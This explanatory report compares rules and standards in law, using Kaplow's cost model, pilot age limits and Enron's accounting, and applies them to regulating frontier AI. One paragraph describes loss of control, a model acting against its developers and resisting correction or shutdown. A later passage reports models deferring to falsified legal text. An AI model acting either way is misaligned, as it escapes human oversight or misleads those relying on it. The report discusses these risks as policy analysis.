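# Rules versus standards in law, and which of them suits frontier AI risk

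## What rules and standards are

A rule is a command whose content the lawmaker settles before anyone acts, so that a court has only the facts left to judge. A standard is a command whose content a court or regulator settles when it judges a particular case. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. Nearly every body of law mixes the two, and lawyers have argued for well over a century about when each works better. Legislators who want to prevent catastrophes from the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems face this choice too. They can set a numerical limit that a developer must not exceed, or they can require the developer to take reasonable care and let a court or regulator decide later whether it did.

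The Harvard legal economist Louis Kaplow illustrated the difference in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) with two laws against driving too fast on an expressway. The rule forbids driving above 55 miles per hour, and the standard forbids driving "at an excessive speed". They differ in when someone decides how fast is too fast. The legislature sets the 55 mph limit ex ante, before people act, so a traffic court needs to know only how fast the car was going. Under the standard, the court must also find out the state of the road, the weather and the traffic, then decide ex post, after the drive is over, what speed was excessive. Drivers have to guess what the court will think. In this report, "adjudicator" means whoever applies the law, which may be a court, a jury, a regulator or an auditor, depending on the field.

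Duncan Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, distinguished rules from standards differently. On his account, a standard refers directly to one of the purposes of the law, such as good faith, due care or fairness, and the judge has to weigh the facts against that purpose. A rule requires an official to respond in a fixed way whenever a few easily recognized facts are present. Kennedy called this quality "formal realizability", a term he took from the nineteenth-century German jurist Rudolf von Ihering, whose prime example was legal capacity by age. If capacity depends only on age, nobody has to inquire whether a particular twenty-year-old has mature judgment. In practice, Kaplow's test and Kennedy's classify most laws the same way, since a command that states only its purpose leaves the detailed content to be decided later.

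The US Constitution uses a rule when it bars anyone under 35 from the presidency. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Rules, Standards, and Principles* (2004) compares this with an imaginary standard that admits only the "sufficiently mature", which might exclude some 60-year-olds and admit some 20-year-olds. The entry also describes a disagreement between the American judges Oliver Wendell Holmes and Benjamin Cardozo over what a driver must do at an unguarded railroad crossing. Holmes wanted a rule requiring drivers to stop and look. Cardozo thought this would be unwise in some situations and preferred a standard of reasonable caution.

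A law's wording alone is a poor guide to whether it is a rule or a standard. If everyone in aviation understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", a law that used the vague phrase would guide pilots exactly as well as an age limit. Kennedy noted that lawyers also disagree about whether a given word is factual enough to be used in a rule. Some antitrust writers thought the idea of competition gives precise answers to particular questions, while others thought it useless to a court without a further set of definite rules.

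### The scale between them

Few laws are purely rules or purely standards. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin 2000) places them on a spectrum according to how clearly people can know the legal result beforehand. "Mothers get custody after a divorce" is a rule, and "custody follows the best interests of the child" is a standard. An exception for mothers who are addicted to drugs would make the rule more complicated, but it would still be a rule, because a mother with a competent lawyer could find out beforehand whether she would get custody. If judges reviewed every circumstance of the family before deciding whether to follow the rule, Korobkin would call it a standard, whatever its wording.

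The best-known worked example concerns airline pilots. In 1983 Colin Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, imagined an official who wants pilots to retire once the danger of keeping them in the cockpit exceeds the cost of replacing them. The danger is the risk of an accident multiplied by its consequences, and the cost is that of finding and training somebody new. Diver wrote three commands that might serve this aim:

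- Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft after turning 60.
- Nobody may fly one who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- Nobody may fly one who falls into a disqualifying category in a set of tables, which combine experience, hours in the air, age, weight, blood pressure, eyesight and many other variables.

Diver judged such formulas by three qualities. A formula is transparent if everyone concerned understands its words the same way, accessible if people can easily apply it to a real situation, and congruent if its results match the policy behind it. The age limit is very transparent, but it grounds many pilots who should go on flying and may miss some who should stop. The unreasonable-risk test is short and seems to match the official's aim, but two examiners may interpret it quite differently. The tables are objective and may separate safe pilots from dangerous ones rather well,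 but they are laborious to use.

Combining the formulas does not remove the trade-off. If the official keeps the age limit but exempts especially robust people in their sixties, the official must then decide how to word the exemption. "Reasonably healthy" is vague, while a requirement to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is perfectly clear but has little to do with flying. An accurate test would need the tables again. The official could instead add a list of factors to the unreasonable-risk test, such as age, alertness and skill, but the list gives a pilot little guidance unless it also fixes how much each factor counts.

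The age limit and the tables differ, but both belong at the rule end of the scale because a pilot can look up the answer under either one before the next flight. How much detail a law contains is separate from when somebody supplies that detail. Kaplow based his later summary of the subject, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), on this distinction.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air-safety regulator, adopted the age limit of 60 in 1959, while conceding that the available data did not show at what age a pilot becomes a hazard. The pilots' union challenged the limit in court and lost. Two decades later it persuaded Congress to order a medical study, and the study panel reported in 1981 that no convincing medical evidence supported 60 or any other specific age. The panel still recommended keeping the limit, because none of the tests it examined could predict a pilot's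 loss of function accurately enough to replace it. Diver found the choice difficult but narrowly favored the existing rule, because it at least saved the expense of contested hearings. Congress raised the age to 65 in 2007.

Lawyers commonly use several forms that fall between rules and standards. In *Problems with Rules* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein classifies these forms, which include factors, guidelines and presumptions.

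A list of factors comes closest to a pure standard. It specifies what the adjudicator should consider but not how to weigh it. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California*, a court held that it would not enforce contract clauses excusing a service provider's negligence if they offended public policy, and it named six features relevant to that question. The answer is clear when none of the six is present, but in most disputes the list does not settle the outcome, so Korobkin classes it as a standard. The US Comptroller of the Currency, who charters national banks, used a similar approach until 1976. The office published five factors, including a new bank's earning prospects and the character of its proposed directors, and barely explained its decisions.

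Guidelines go further by giving officials a recommended answer from which they may depart. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describes how the federal Parole Board adopted them. In the late 1960s the board had 33 very general factors to consider and gave prisoners no reasons for its decisions. In 1971 it began to rate each prisoner on the severity of the offense and the probability of reoffending. Each combination of ratings had a range of detention periods, though board members could still go outside it.

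A presumption is even closer to a rule. If a defined fact is present, the legal result follows unless someone proves the case is an exception. The US Social Security Administration adopted a version of this when it published a medical appendix listing levels of impairment at which it would presume that a benefits applicant was disabled.

Some writers also distinguish principles, which guide the reading of other laws and do not decide cases by themselves. In 1889 a New York court stopped a murderer from inheriting from his victim, although the statute on wills would have let him. The court relied on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong.

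Engineers and standards bodies use the word "standard" for detailed specifications, such as the dimensions of a screw thread or the steps of a laboratory test. In legal theory, these technical standards are closer to rules, because their drafters settle the content before anyone acts on it. A call for "AI safety standards" may therefore mean a precise testing protocol, which is close to a rule, or a general duty of care, which is close to a standard in the legal sense.

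### Where the debate came from

Jurists have compared rules and standards since at least the nineteenth century, when Ihering held that rules restrain arbitrary officials and make the law predictable but serve the law's aims less precisely. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) began the economic treatment by presenting the precision of a law as a choice with costs and benefits. Two years later, Kennedy denied that any neutral calculation could settle the choice between rules and standards. He argued that people who favor firm rules in contract law tend to reason as individualists and those who favor standards as altruists, so a dispute about legal form is partly a dispute about what people owe each other. He confined the claim to private law, and it does not automatically apply to safety regulation.

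Diver applied the economic approach to government agencies. Borrowing loosely from Ehrlich and Posner, he asked how a law's precision affects compliance, the costs of writing and applying the law, and how often it covers cases it shouldn't or misses cases it should cover. He concluded that the best degree of precision varies by law and that generalizations about it are suspect. The Administrative Conference, for which he had written an earlier version of the study, gave agencies similar advice. Kaplow then contributed the definition based on timing and used it to compare the cost of writing a law with the cost of using it.

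### Frontier AI and the harms people fear

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model may be unremarkable a year later. A model is a computer program that a developer trains on very large amounts of text and other data. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and help plan experiments. Only a handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build frontier models because the work takes scarce skills and a great deal of expensive computing hardware.

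The debate centers on two kinds of severe harm. One is misuse that could kill many people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, gives cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples. The other is loss of control, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot correct it or shut it down. Amodei argues that the chance of disaster depends on how AI is developed, rather than being fixed. In his view, the danger of misuse depends on what safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. The danger of losing control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing "(or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong.

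Developers try to detect dangerous abilities before release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes one kind of test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, with and without a model's help, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Some developers have published safety frameworks, documents that explain how they will assess and limit severe risks. These documents list in advance the abilities that would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with only basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

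Such abilities tend to grow over a succession of models, with no obvious date of arrival. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a record of the company's "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training (a lower figure is better). The loss has fallen over time at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted curves to four measures of capability and reported strong evidence of acceleration in three, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, systems that work through a problem at length before they answer. A particular ability could still jump suddenly. But a falling loss curve does not by itself show at what point models stop being tolerable and become dangerous.

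The FAA had a similar problem in 1959 when it set an age limit for pilots. Pilots don't become dangerous at any particular age, and the agency chose 60 because it had no better line. With frontier AI, too, somebody has to decide where developers must stop or add safeguards. In November 2026, as Kaplan recounts, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies each adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. A company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. The loss figure would work much like the age of 60. The milestone could be another measured quantity, or it could depend on somebody's judgment that the company understands its models well enough to go on.

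## The cost of writing a law against the cost of applying it

Working out what a law requires costs money. With a rule, the lawmaker pays for this once, while with a standard, everyone who wants to obey pays for an estimate of what it requires, and the court pays again in each case that reaches it. Kaplow argued that much of the choice between rules and standards depends on which is cheaper, and he modeled the comparison with some short algebra in an appendix to his 1992 article.

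### Kaplow's model

In the model, a law goes through enactment, private choice and enforcement. At enactment, the lawmaker pays for research, hearings and drafting. A rule costs more to enact than a standard, by an amount k, because the lawmaker has to work out what conduct meets the goal as well as state the goal.

Next, people who are about to act decide whether to pay for advice about what the law requires. Advice costs c_r under a rule and c_s under a standard, where the adviser has to predict a judgment instead of reading a text. The difference is c. Enforcement comes last. Each of n actors has a probability p of causing harm that leads to a case, and each case costs e more under a standard because the court must decide what the law required as well as what happened.

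Whether anyone buys advice depends on I, the value of knowing the law. This is the gain from acting on the right answer instead of a guess. A factory that would store its chemicals in the same tank whatever its lawyers advised has an I of zero. Actors buy advice when I exceeds the price, and since advice is cheaper under a rule, only three situations are possible:

| Who buys advice | The rule costs more overall if |
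|---|---|
| Nobody, under either form | k > npe |
| Everybody, under either form | k > nc + npe |
| Everybody under the rule, nobody under the standard | k > n(I − c_r) + the difference in enforcement costs |

In the last row, the enforcement term no longer reduces to npe, because actors who know the law behave differently from those who don't and so may cause fewer cases. That row also includes I as a gain to society, which makes sense only if the penalty an actor avoids is about as large as the harm the actor would have done.

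Kaplow compares a rule and a standard with the same content, so the rule forbids exactly what a court would have condemned under the standard. Neither is more accurate, and they differ only in who has to work out the content and how often.

Suppose a state wants factories to store a solvent safely, and writing a detailed rule would cost $2 million more than writing a standard that requires reasonable care. Advice costs each factory $30,000 under the rule and $50,000 under the standard. Each factory has a 1 percent chance of causing a case, which costs $100,000 more under the standard. If every factory takes advice, the standard costs an extra $21,000 per factory on average, made up of $20,000 for advice and $1,000 for enforcement. Dividing $2 million by $21,000 gives about 95, so the rule is cheaper if the state has more than 95 factories. If it has ten, the standard adds only $210,000, far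 less than the $2 million saved by not writing the rule. If no factory takes advice under either form, only the $1,000 remains, and the rule is cheaper only if the state has more than 2,000 factories.

These figures assume that each court decides the question afresh. Where courts follow precedent, later factory owners can read the first judgment much as they would read a rule, and the standard's extra costs stop. Suppose the factories open one after another and a single judgment settles the question. On average, the owners of 100 factories will pay the higher price for advice before that judgment, a total of $2 million, and the extra cost of the court's work arises once. The standard's expected extra cost is therefore at most about $2.1 million, however many factories follow, and the break-even point rises from 95 factories to about 300. Precedent helps much less if all the factories open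 in the same year, because their owners will have built the tanks before the first judgment arrives.

The model also assumes that the state will bring the cases. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, start from the observation that enforcement is expensive and states sometimes skip it. If a factory openly breaks a precise rule and nothing happens, its competitors learn that the agency probably lacks the money or staff to act, and that they can break the rule too. If nothing happens under a standard, they learn less, since the agency may simply have thought the conduct reasonable. Some will therefore keep complying with a law that the state could not have enforced. The result is theoretical, and it weakens if firms can judge an agency's strength in another way, such as by reading its published budget. But it gives a poorly funded regulator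 a reason, unrelated to drafting costs, to prefer a standard.

### A handful of developers

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so n is small, which on the solvent figures firmly favors a standard. If ten developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a case, there is about a 90 percent chance that none of them will. A legislature that spent $2 million specifying their exact duties would probably have settled details that no court would ever need to decide.

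The result reverses if advice under the standard becomes very expensive. Suppose that knowing the law is worth $5 million to each developer, perhaps because it determines whether to delay a release by several months, but that a useful prediction of what a court would call reasonable costs $6 million because no court has yet judged a comparable case. None of the ten developers will buy the prediction. They will all guess, and some will be careless while others hold back models they could safely have released. Under a rule, each would pay $30,000 for the answer and come out $4.97 million ahead, for a total gain of $49.7 million against a k of $2 million. A single developer would be enough to justify the rule, and with ten the legislature could spend almost $50 million on drafting before the standard became the better choice.

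With so few developers, the rule is the better choice only when the stakes are high and the verdict is also very hard to predict. If knowing the law is worth $5 million but a good prediction still costs $50,000, every developer buys the prediction, and the rule saves the same $21,000 per developer that it saved per factory. Both conditions could hold when a general duty of reasonable care first applies to catastrophic AI risk, but the second would hold less clearly after a few judgments.

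Both calculations assume that $2 million will buy the right content for the rule. When the FAA chose an age limit for pilots, it could not buy the right answer. If nobody yet knows which measurements separate a tolerable model from a dangerous one, the legislature is paying for a guess. A developer still gains from knowing the rule, because it can avoid the penalty, but society gains little when developers obey the wrong rule, and the $4.97 million no longer measures anything useful. A court judging the case later has the same scientific problem, though it does know what the model went on to do.

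The number n counts the occasions on which the same legal content applies, which may be more or fewer than the number of companies. Millions of drivers decide every day how fast to go on an open expressway, so it makes sense to settle that in advance. Hardly anyone has to decide how fast to drive an overloaded truck across a flooded bridge at night, so a rule for that case would not be worth a legislature's time. Kaplow drew the line between rules and standards by frequency in this sense. The more varied the conduct, the fewer occasions each specific provision covers, and the stronger the case for working out the content only if a dispute arises.

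Frontier AI raises both frequent and rare questions. If ten developers each release four models a year, the question of which tests to run before release comes up 40 times, in roughly the same form. The question of what to do about one model that behaves strangely in one test may come up once. So even a small industry can have a few questions that come up often enough for rules, and these will tend to be about recurring steps in development.

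### Rules that go out of date

When the regulated activity changes, the lawmaker has to redo the research behind a rule and bear the drafting cost, k, again. Kaplow treated obsolescence as part of the same cost comparison, so the relevant n is the number of occasions on which the rule applies between revisions.

With 40 releases a year and fresh advice for each, the standard in the solvent example would cost an extra $840,000 annually. A $2 million rule would therefore have to stay current for nearly two and a half years to pay for itself, and it never would if the legislature had to replace it every year at full price. Revision may well be cheaper than the first draft, since the staff and much of the research already exist. A regulator can also usually amend a rule faster than a legislature can. With the more expensive prediction, at $4.97 million a release, even a $2 million revision every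 year would be trivial by comparison.

Vincy Fon and Francesco Parisi modeled the same problem in *On the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules* (2007). In their model, a lawmaker chooses how specific to make a law, and should make it less specific the faster the regulated activity changes, because detail then loses its value sooner.

The pilots' age limit stood for almost half a century, and the rate at which people age did not increase over that time. A numerical limit on AI models would have to keep up with capabilities that Epoch AI found to be accelerating. Standards also become outdated. A ruling that certain precautions were reasonable for one generation of models may mislead the developers of the next, and somebody then has to pay to litigate the question again. But a standard avoids the cost of revisions that turn out to be unnecessary.

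### Whether machines can make the choice unnecessary

Nearly all the costs in the model are costs of finding out what the law requires, and AI could reduce them. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2017) predicted that AI would reduce them so much that lawmakers would no longer have to choose between rules and standards. Legislators would state a complex goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalog of simple commands, called micro-directives, one for every possible scenario. For example, a driver on an expressway might see a speed limit on the dashboard, recalculated from the rain, the traffic and the state of the road. This limit would be as definite as a fixed 55 mph limit but would adjust to conditions, as a ban on excessive speed does.

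The legal scholar John McGinnis, by contrast, expects cheap computation to favor standards over rules. In Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, he argues that standards can evolve as courts apply them to new facts, but that they leave the law uncertain. Better legal search and prediction reduce that uncertainty, so the law can make more use of standards. In the model's terms, McGinnis expects c_s to fall, while Casey and Niblett expect k to fall as well. Both forecasts depend on a machine that can reliably work out what the law requires in a new situation.

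Recent experiments with large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, give some idea of how close that is. One repeats a test by Klerman and Spamann (2024) that directly compared a rule with a standard. They gave 61 US federal judges a fictitious car accident in which a driver had badly injured his passenger, a friend. A court had put her pain and suffering and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, and the judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied. For the experiment, some judges sat in Wyoming, which has a rule that courts use the law of the place where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, which has a standard that courts use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took that to mean the state where both people lived.

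The judges followed the law about 77 percent of the time under the rule and less than half the time under the standard. Because there were so few judges, Klerman and Spamann called this "at best weak evidence" that rules constrain more than standards do.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) then gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the same papers 200 times. It followed the law in every run, under both the rule and the standard, while the judges followed it 52 percent of the time overall. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent, and the only models that did worse than the judges were older ones that do not reason at length before answering. The result fits an earlier experiment with a simulated war-crimes appeal, which Posner and Saran (2026) reported in *Judge AI*. In that experiment, GPT-4o applied precedent correctly and disregarded how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while sympathy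 influenced the 31 federal judges who had decided the same appeal.

On this evidence a machine can apply a standard as consistently as a rule, at very little cost. But the South Dakota standard was easy to apply, because Posner and Saran built the case to have one correct answer, the state where both people lived, and supplied the precedents that pointed to it. Those precedents had already settled most of what a rule's drafters would have had to decide. Posner and Saran are also unsure that South Dakota law is so definite, and they suggest that some of the judges' "errors" may have been a legitimate use of the discretion that a standard allows.

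The gap between GPT-5 and the judges also makes GPT-5 less useful as a source of cheap legal advice, because a driver or a developer wants to know what the court will do. GPT-5 always gave the officially correct answer and the judges gave it 52 percent of the time, so its answers would have predicted their decisions little better than a coin toss. The judges seem to have disliked the cap on damages, since they applied it in 31 percent of their cases when the law required it in 46 percent. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under the rule and 17 under the standard, so GPT-5's advice would have been less useful under the standard, where people needed it most.

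A system built to forecast judges might do better than one asked to act as a judge, and Posner and Saran review several studies in which models predict real outcomes with growing accuracy. If it doesn't, the saving depends on letting a machine decide the case too. The American Arbitration Association has already developed an AI arbitration platform, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture by Posner. Such platforms are meant to decide cases much faster and more cheaply, which would lower e in the model.

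Courts are more reluctant. In February 2026 a federal appeals court commented on a trial judge who had told a newspaper about using AI in his work, and quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*, 2026). Posner told his audience that in a close case, "I want a human to flip the coin". He expects judges to use AI quietly and go on deciding cases themselves.

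If a machine decided cases, people subject to the law would need it to answer the same question the same way each time. In a 2025 experiment described by Posner and Saran, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win a series of hypothetical disputes. Some models changed their answers to identical questions in up to half of the disputes, even on the setting meant to remove randomness. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) varied the wording of questions about the ordinary meaning of legal terms while keeping their content as constant as possible, and concluded that training on huge amounts of text does not by itself prepare a model for the task.

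GPT-5 gave 200 correct answers, so newer models may have much less of this inconsistency, but changes in a model's answers over time are harder to fix. Carissa Chen put 100 historical questions of interpretation to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries, and found such changes. According to Harvard Law School, she argues that the same product might answer the same question differently within a few months. If a developer consults the model in January and is judged in July, an update in between amounts to a change in the law. The government could freeze the model, but it would then have to pay to test and replace it as the world changed, which is the recurring k of an aging rule.

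An adjudicator must also handle evidence from parties who want to win. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws repeal, extend or correct one another, using legal texts that had been subtly altered, for example by changing the date a law took effect. The models tended to follow the false text over their own knowledge, even though the instructions allowed them to disregard the text, and larger models did so more. The test covered mostly small and mid-sized models, so it may exaggerate the weakness of the best ones. The weakness still matters for AI regulation, because the developer under investigation would supply most of the documents.

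Even a consistent and well-defended model may be judging the wrong thing. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three recent models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, grade legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. All three ranked the versions of the reasoning in the same order. They matched human graders 96 to 98 percent of the time on whether something occurred in the text. But their scores for quality correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The human graders also disagreed with each other a good deal, so their average is an unreliable benchmark. Still, the models did better on the kind of question involved in applying a rule than on the kind involved in applying a standard.

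The disagreement among the humans may also mean that there was no single right score. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes this point about judges who have consulted chatbots on the meaning of words such as "landscaping". Those judges assume that one correct answer exists and that a model can supply it, and most critics have attacked only the second assumption. Whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" under a ban on vehicles in a park is partly a decision about what the ban should do. If a machine returns a confident yes, somebody has made that decision without noticing. Casey and Niblett's catalog would contain a very large number of such decisions, and the lawmakers who stated the general goal would have made few of them.

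One way to recover control is to write more exact instructions. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) shows that different models can disagree about whether the same behavior complies with a written principle of the kind developers use to train AI systems. The paper tests two remedies on 5,000 real conversations with chatbots. The first revises an ambiguous principle repeatedly until a panel of models disagrees about it less, much as an agency clarifies a vague statute. The second tells the models which method of interpretation to use, as courts do with their conventions for reading statutes. Both made the judgments significantly more consistent, but they did so by making the principles more like rules. A machine did much of the redrafting, so k was probably far lower than it would be for a legislature.

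Casey and Niblett's forecast is most plausible for activities like driving, where a machine can learn from millions of similar trips and collisions. Catastrophic AI risk offers very few comparable cases. Having so few developers makes a rule expensive per developer, and it also leaves a prediction machine short of data, so the $6 million prediction in the example may stay expensive long after ordinary legal advice has become almost free.

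## How rules miss their target and how people design around them

Kaplow's cost model compares a rule with a standard that forbids exactly the same conduct. Real rules seldom fit their purpose so well, because most rely on a proxy, which officials can measure in place of what they want to control. A legislature wants to reduce the chance of a collision and the harm it would do, but a police officer can't measure either from the roadside, so the law limits speed. A 55 mph limit therefore prohibits driving at 60 on a dry, empty expressway at noon (over-inclusion) and allows driving at 50 in thick fog (under-inclusion).

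Moving the limit reduces one error by increasing the other. A 40 mph limit would catch more of the drivers in fog, but also many harmless ones. To reduce both, the legislature needs a better proxy, such as a limit that drops to 35 mph when sensors detect fog, but a better proxy is usually harder to write and to obey.

### Simple and complex versions of each form

Critics of rules often compare a one-line rule with a court that weighs every circumstance. Kaplow objected that the two differ in their amount of detail as well as in whether the law's content is set before or after people act, although either form can be simple or complex. Diver's tables for pilots, for example, are a complex rule. A standard can be applied crudely, as when a busy traffic court treats any speed above 65 mph as excessive, whatever the weather.

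US tax law uses both a standard and a rule for depreciation. One section of the tax code lets a business deduct "a reasonable allowance" for wear and tear on its property, which is a standard. For most property, the next section replaces that phrase with a schedule, which is a rule. The schedule draws finer distinctions than a jury would if asked what was reasonable. A business writes off a computer over five years, an office desk over seven and a rental apartment building over 27.5.

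Much of the over- and under-inclusion that people blame on rules therefore comes from their simplicity, and lawmakers can reduce it by writing more detailed ones. But detail helps only if the drafters know which facts matter. Nobody had a test accurate enough to replace the pilots' age limit, so a longer rule would probably have been no better. A court that judges after the fact may know more than the drafters did, and in that case waiting can improve accuracy.

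### What the errors cost

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to require extra safeguards before a company releases an AI model. Let L_m be the loss if the model is dangerous and the regulator misses it, and L_b the burden on the company if the model is harmless and the regulator intervenes anyway. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, doing nothing costs p × L_m on average, and intervening costs (1 − p) × L_b. Assuming the safeguards work, intervention is the cheaper choice when

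p > L_b / (L_b + L_m).

If a missed catastrophe and an unnecessary delay would cost the same, the regulator should act only when danger is more likely than not. If the catastrophe would cost $10 billion and the delay $10 million, the regulator should act when the probability of danger exceeds about 0.1 percent.

We can use the same losses to compare rules and standards. Suppose two of 100 models are dangerous. A fixed rule misses 30 percent of the dangerous models and burdens 20 harmless ones. Under a standard, an adjudicator examines each model before release. A well-informed adjudicator misses 10 percent of the dangerous models and an ill-informed one misses half. Either adjudicator burdens five harmless models.

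| Who decides | Loss from missed dangers | Burden on harmless models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.6 × $10bn = $6bn | 20 × $10m = $0.2bn | $6.2bn |
| Well-informed adjudicator | 0.2 × $10bn = $2bn | 5 × $10m = $0.05bn | $2.05bn |
| Ill-informed adjudicator | 1 × $10bn = $10bn | 5 × $10m = $0.05bn | $10.05bn |

These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Because missing a dangerous model causes a much larger loss than a false alarm, the miss rate decides the result. The adjudicator's fifteen fewer false alarms offset less than one percentage point of misses, so the standard beats the rule only if the adjudicator misses less than about 31 percent of the dangerous models. The usual complaint that rules burden harmless conduct hardly matters in this example.

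An unnecessary intervention costs so little, at $10 million, that the cheapest policy would be to require the safeguards for all 100 models, for a total of $980 million. A 2 percent chance of danger is twenty times the threshold for intervening, so a regulator with no other information should always intervene. But if an unnecessary intervention cost $1 billion, perhaps because it kept a valuable medical tool off the market for a year, the blanket policy would cost $98 billion. The fixed rule would cost $26 billion, and even the ill-informed adjudicator would cost less than that, at $15 billion. People who agree about the danger can therefore still disagree about legal form because they disagree about the cost of delay.

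### Accounting tests with a number in them

The miss rate is 30 percent if developers build the same models with or without the rule. But people who know where a rule draws the line can design around it. A developer might, for example, stop just short of a limit on training compute. Suppose developers did this with half of the dangerous models the rule would have caught, and the models stayed just as dangerous. The miss rate would rise to 65 percent and the expected loss to $13.2 billion, more than under the ill-informed adjudicator.

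Some of the best-documented examples come from company accounts. A company that borrows money to buy an aircraft shows the aircraft and the debt on its balance sheet, while a company that rents one for a week shows neither. Long leases fall in between. In 1976 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the accounting rules for US companies, decided that a lease should count as a purchase if it met any one of four tests. One test was whether the lease ran for at least 75 percent of the asset's useful life, and another was whether the payments had a present value of at least 90 percent of the asset's value. A company leasing a $100 million aircraft could therefore keep all of the debt off its balance sheet if the payments had a present value of $89 million rather than $90 million, as long as the lease met none of the other tests.

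Companies arranged their leases accordingly. A staff study by the US securities regulator, the SEC (2005), found that lease terms clustered close to the bright lines without crossing them. According to the magazine CFO, the staff called lease structuring "an industry unto itself". Two years earlier, FASB's own chairman, Robert Herz, had told the magazine that the rules let companies keep all their leases off the balance sheet.

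The SEC's staff estimated from a sample of 200 companies that US public companies owed about $1.25 trillion in future payments on leases they treated as rentals, against $45 billion on leases they treated as purchases. Many of the rentals were ordinary, so the ratio does not measure avoidance, and the clustering is better evidence of it. The staff also observed that critics would think much better of the tests if companies still signed the kinds of leases that existed when FASB wrote the tests. The tests had become less accurate because companies were writing leases to fit them.

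The energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001, used another numerical test, this one for special purpose entities, which companies create for limited purposes such as holding particular assets. A company could leave such an entity's debts out of its own accounts if an independent owner controlled the entity and had invested equity worth at least 3 percent of its assets, with that money at risk throughout. According to *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), an inquiry conducted for Enron's board, the SEC's staff regarded 3 percent as a minimum and thought the right figure depended on the circumstances, but Enron aimed for the minimum.

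In one case, Enron failed to meet even the outside equity requirement. In 1997 it wanted a new partner to buy a pension fund's share of a joint investment for $383 million. It helped one of its employees create an entity called Chewco to buy the share, could not find an outside investor, and financed the purchase almost entirely with debt. Chewco's outside equity was at least $6.6 million short, more than half the required amount. Enron's auditor, Andersen, said that Enron had shown it about $11.4 million from an unrelated bank. Andersen said it learned only later that a separate agreement provided cash collateral for half of the bank's stake, so that only the other half was at risk (reported by Hart Energy). When Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001, it added $711 million to its reported debt for 1997 alone because of Chewco and the joint investment.

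Chewco broke the rule instead of getting around it, and the number made the breach easy to establish once Enron and Andersen looked closely. Another group of entities, the Raptors, was closer to deliberate avoidance. Enron had to report losses when its stakes in other companies lost value. The Raptors contracted to cover those losses, so Enron could report offsetting gains. A partnership managed by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, supplied the outside equity that was meant to keep the Raptors off Enron's balance sheet. But the Raptors had mostly Enron's own stock to pay with, so Enron was insuring itself.

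The Raptors accounted for $532 million of the $650 million in pre-tax earnings that Enron reported for the last two quarters of 2000. When Enron's shares and investments lost value, two of the Raptors could no longer cover what they owed. Powers and colleagues concluded that Enron had apparently designed these deals to circumvent accounting rules, and had probably still got the accounting wrong. Enron is therefore weaker evidence than the leases are that a company can escape a rule while obeying it. It does show that a 3 percent stake reveals little about who bears the risk.

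FASB replaced both tests. In 2003 it began to require that, for many special purpose entities, companies determine who would bear most of the losses and receive most of the gains. It kept a numerical threshold, now 10 percent, but only as a presumption that a smaller equity stake was too little. The SEC's staff considered the new approach an improvement. However, FASB had exempted entities that passively held assets such as mortgages and passed on the income. The conditions for this exemption limited how an entity could manage its assets but hardly mentioned its debts. Companies used exempt entities to hold long-term assets with short-term borrowing. Somebody had to keep renewing that borrowing, but accountants accepted that the entities were still passive. FASB abolished the exemption in 2009.

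FASB reduced the reward for avoiding its lease rules. Since 2019, US public companies have had to put nearly every lease longer than twelve months on the balance sheet. FASB also replaced the 90 percent test with a vaguer one, whether the payments cover "substantially all" of the asset's value, though its guidance accepts 90 percent as a reasonable reading of that phrase. The result matters less to companies now because it mainly affects how they spread the expense over the years. They can still keep a lease off the balance sheet by limiting it to twelve months, but that hides only about a year's rent.

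### Tax shelters and rare transactions

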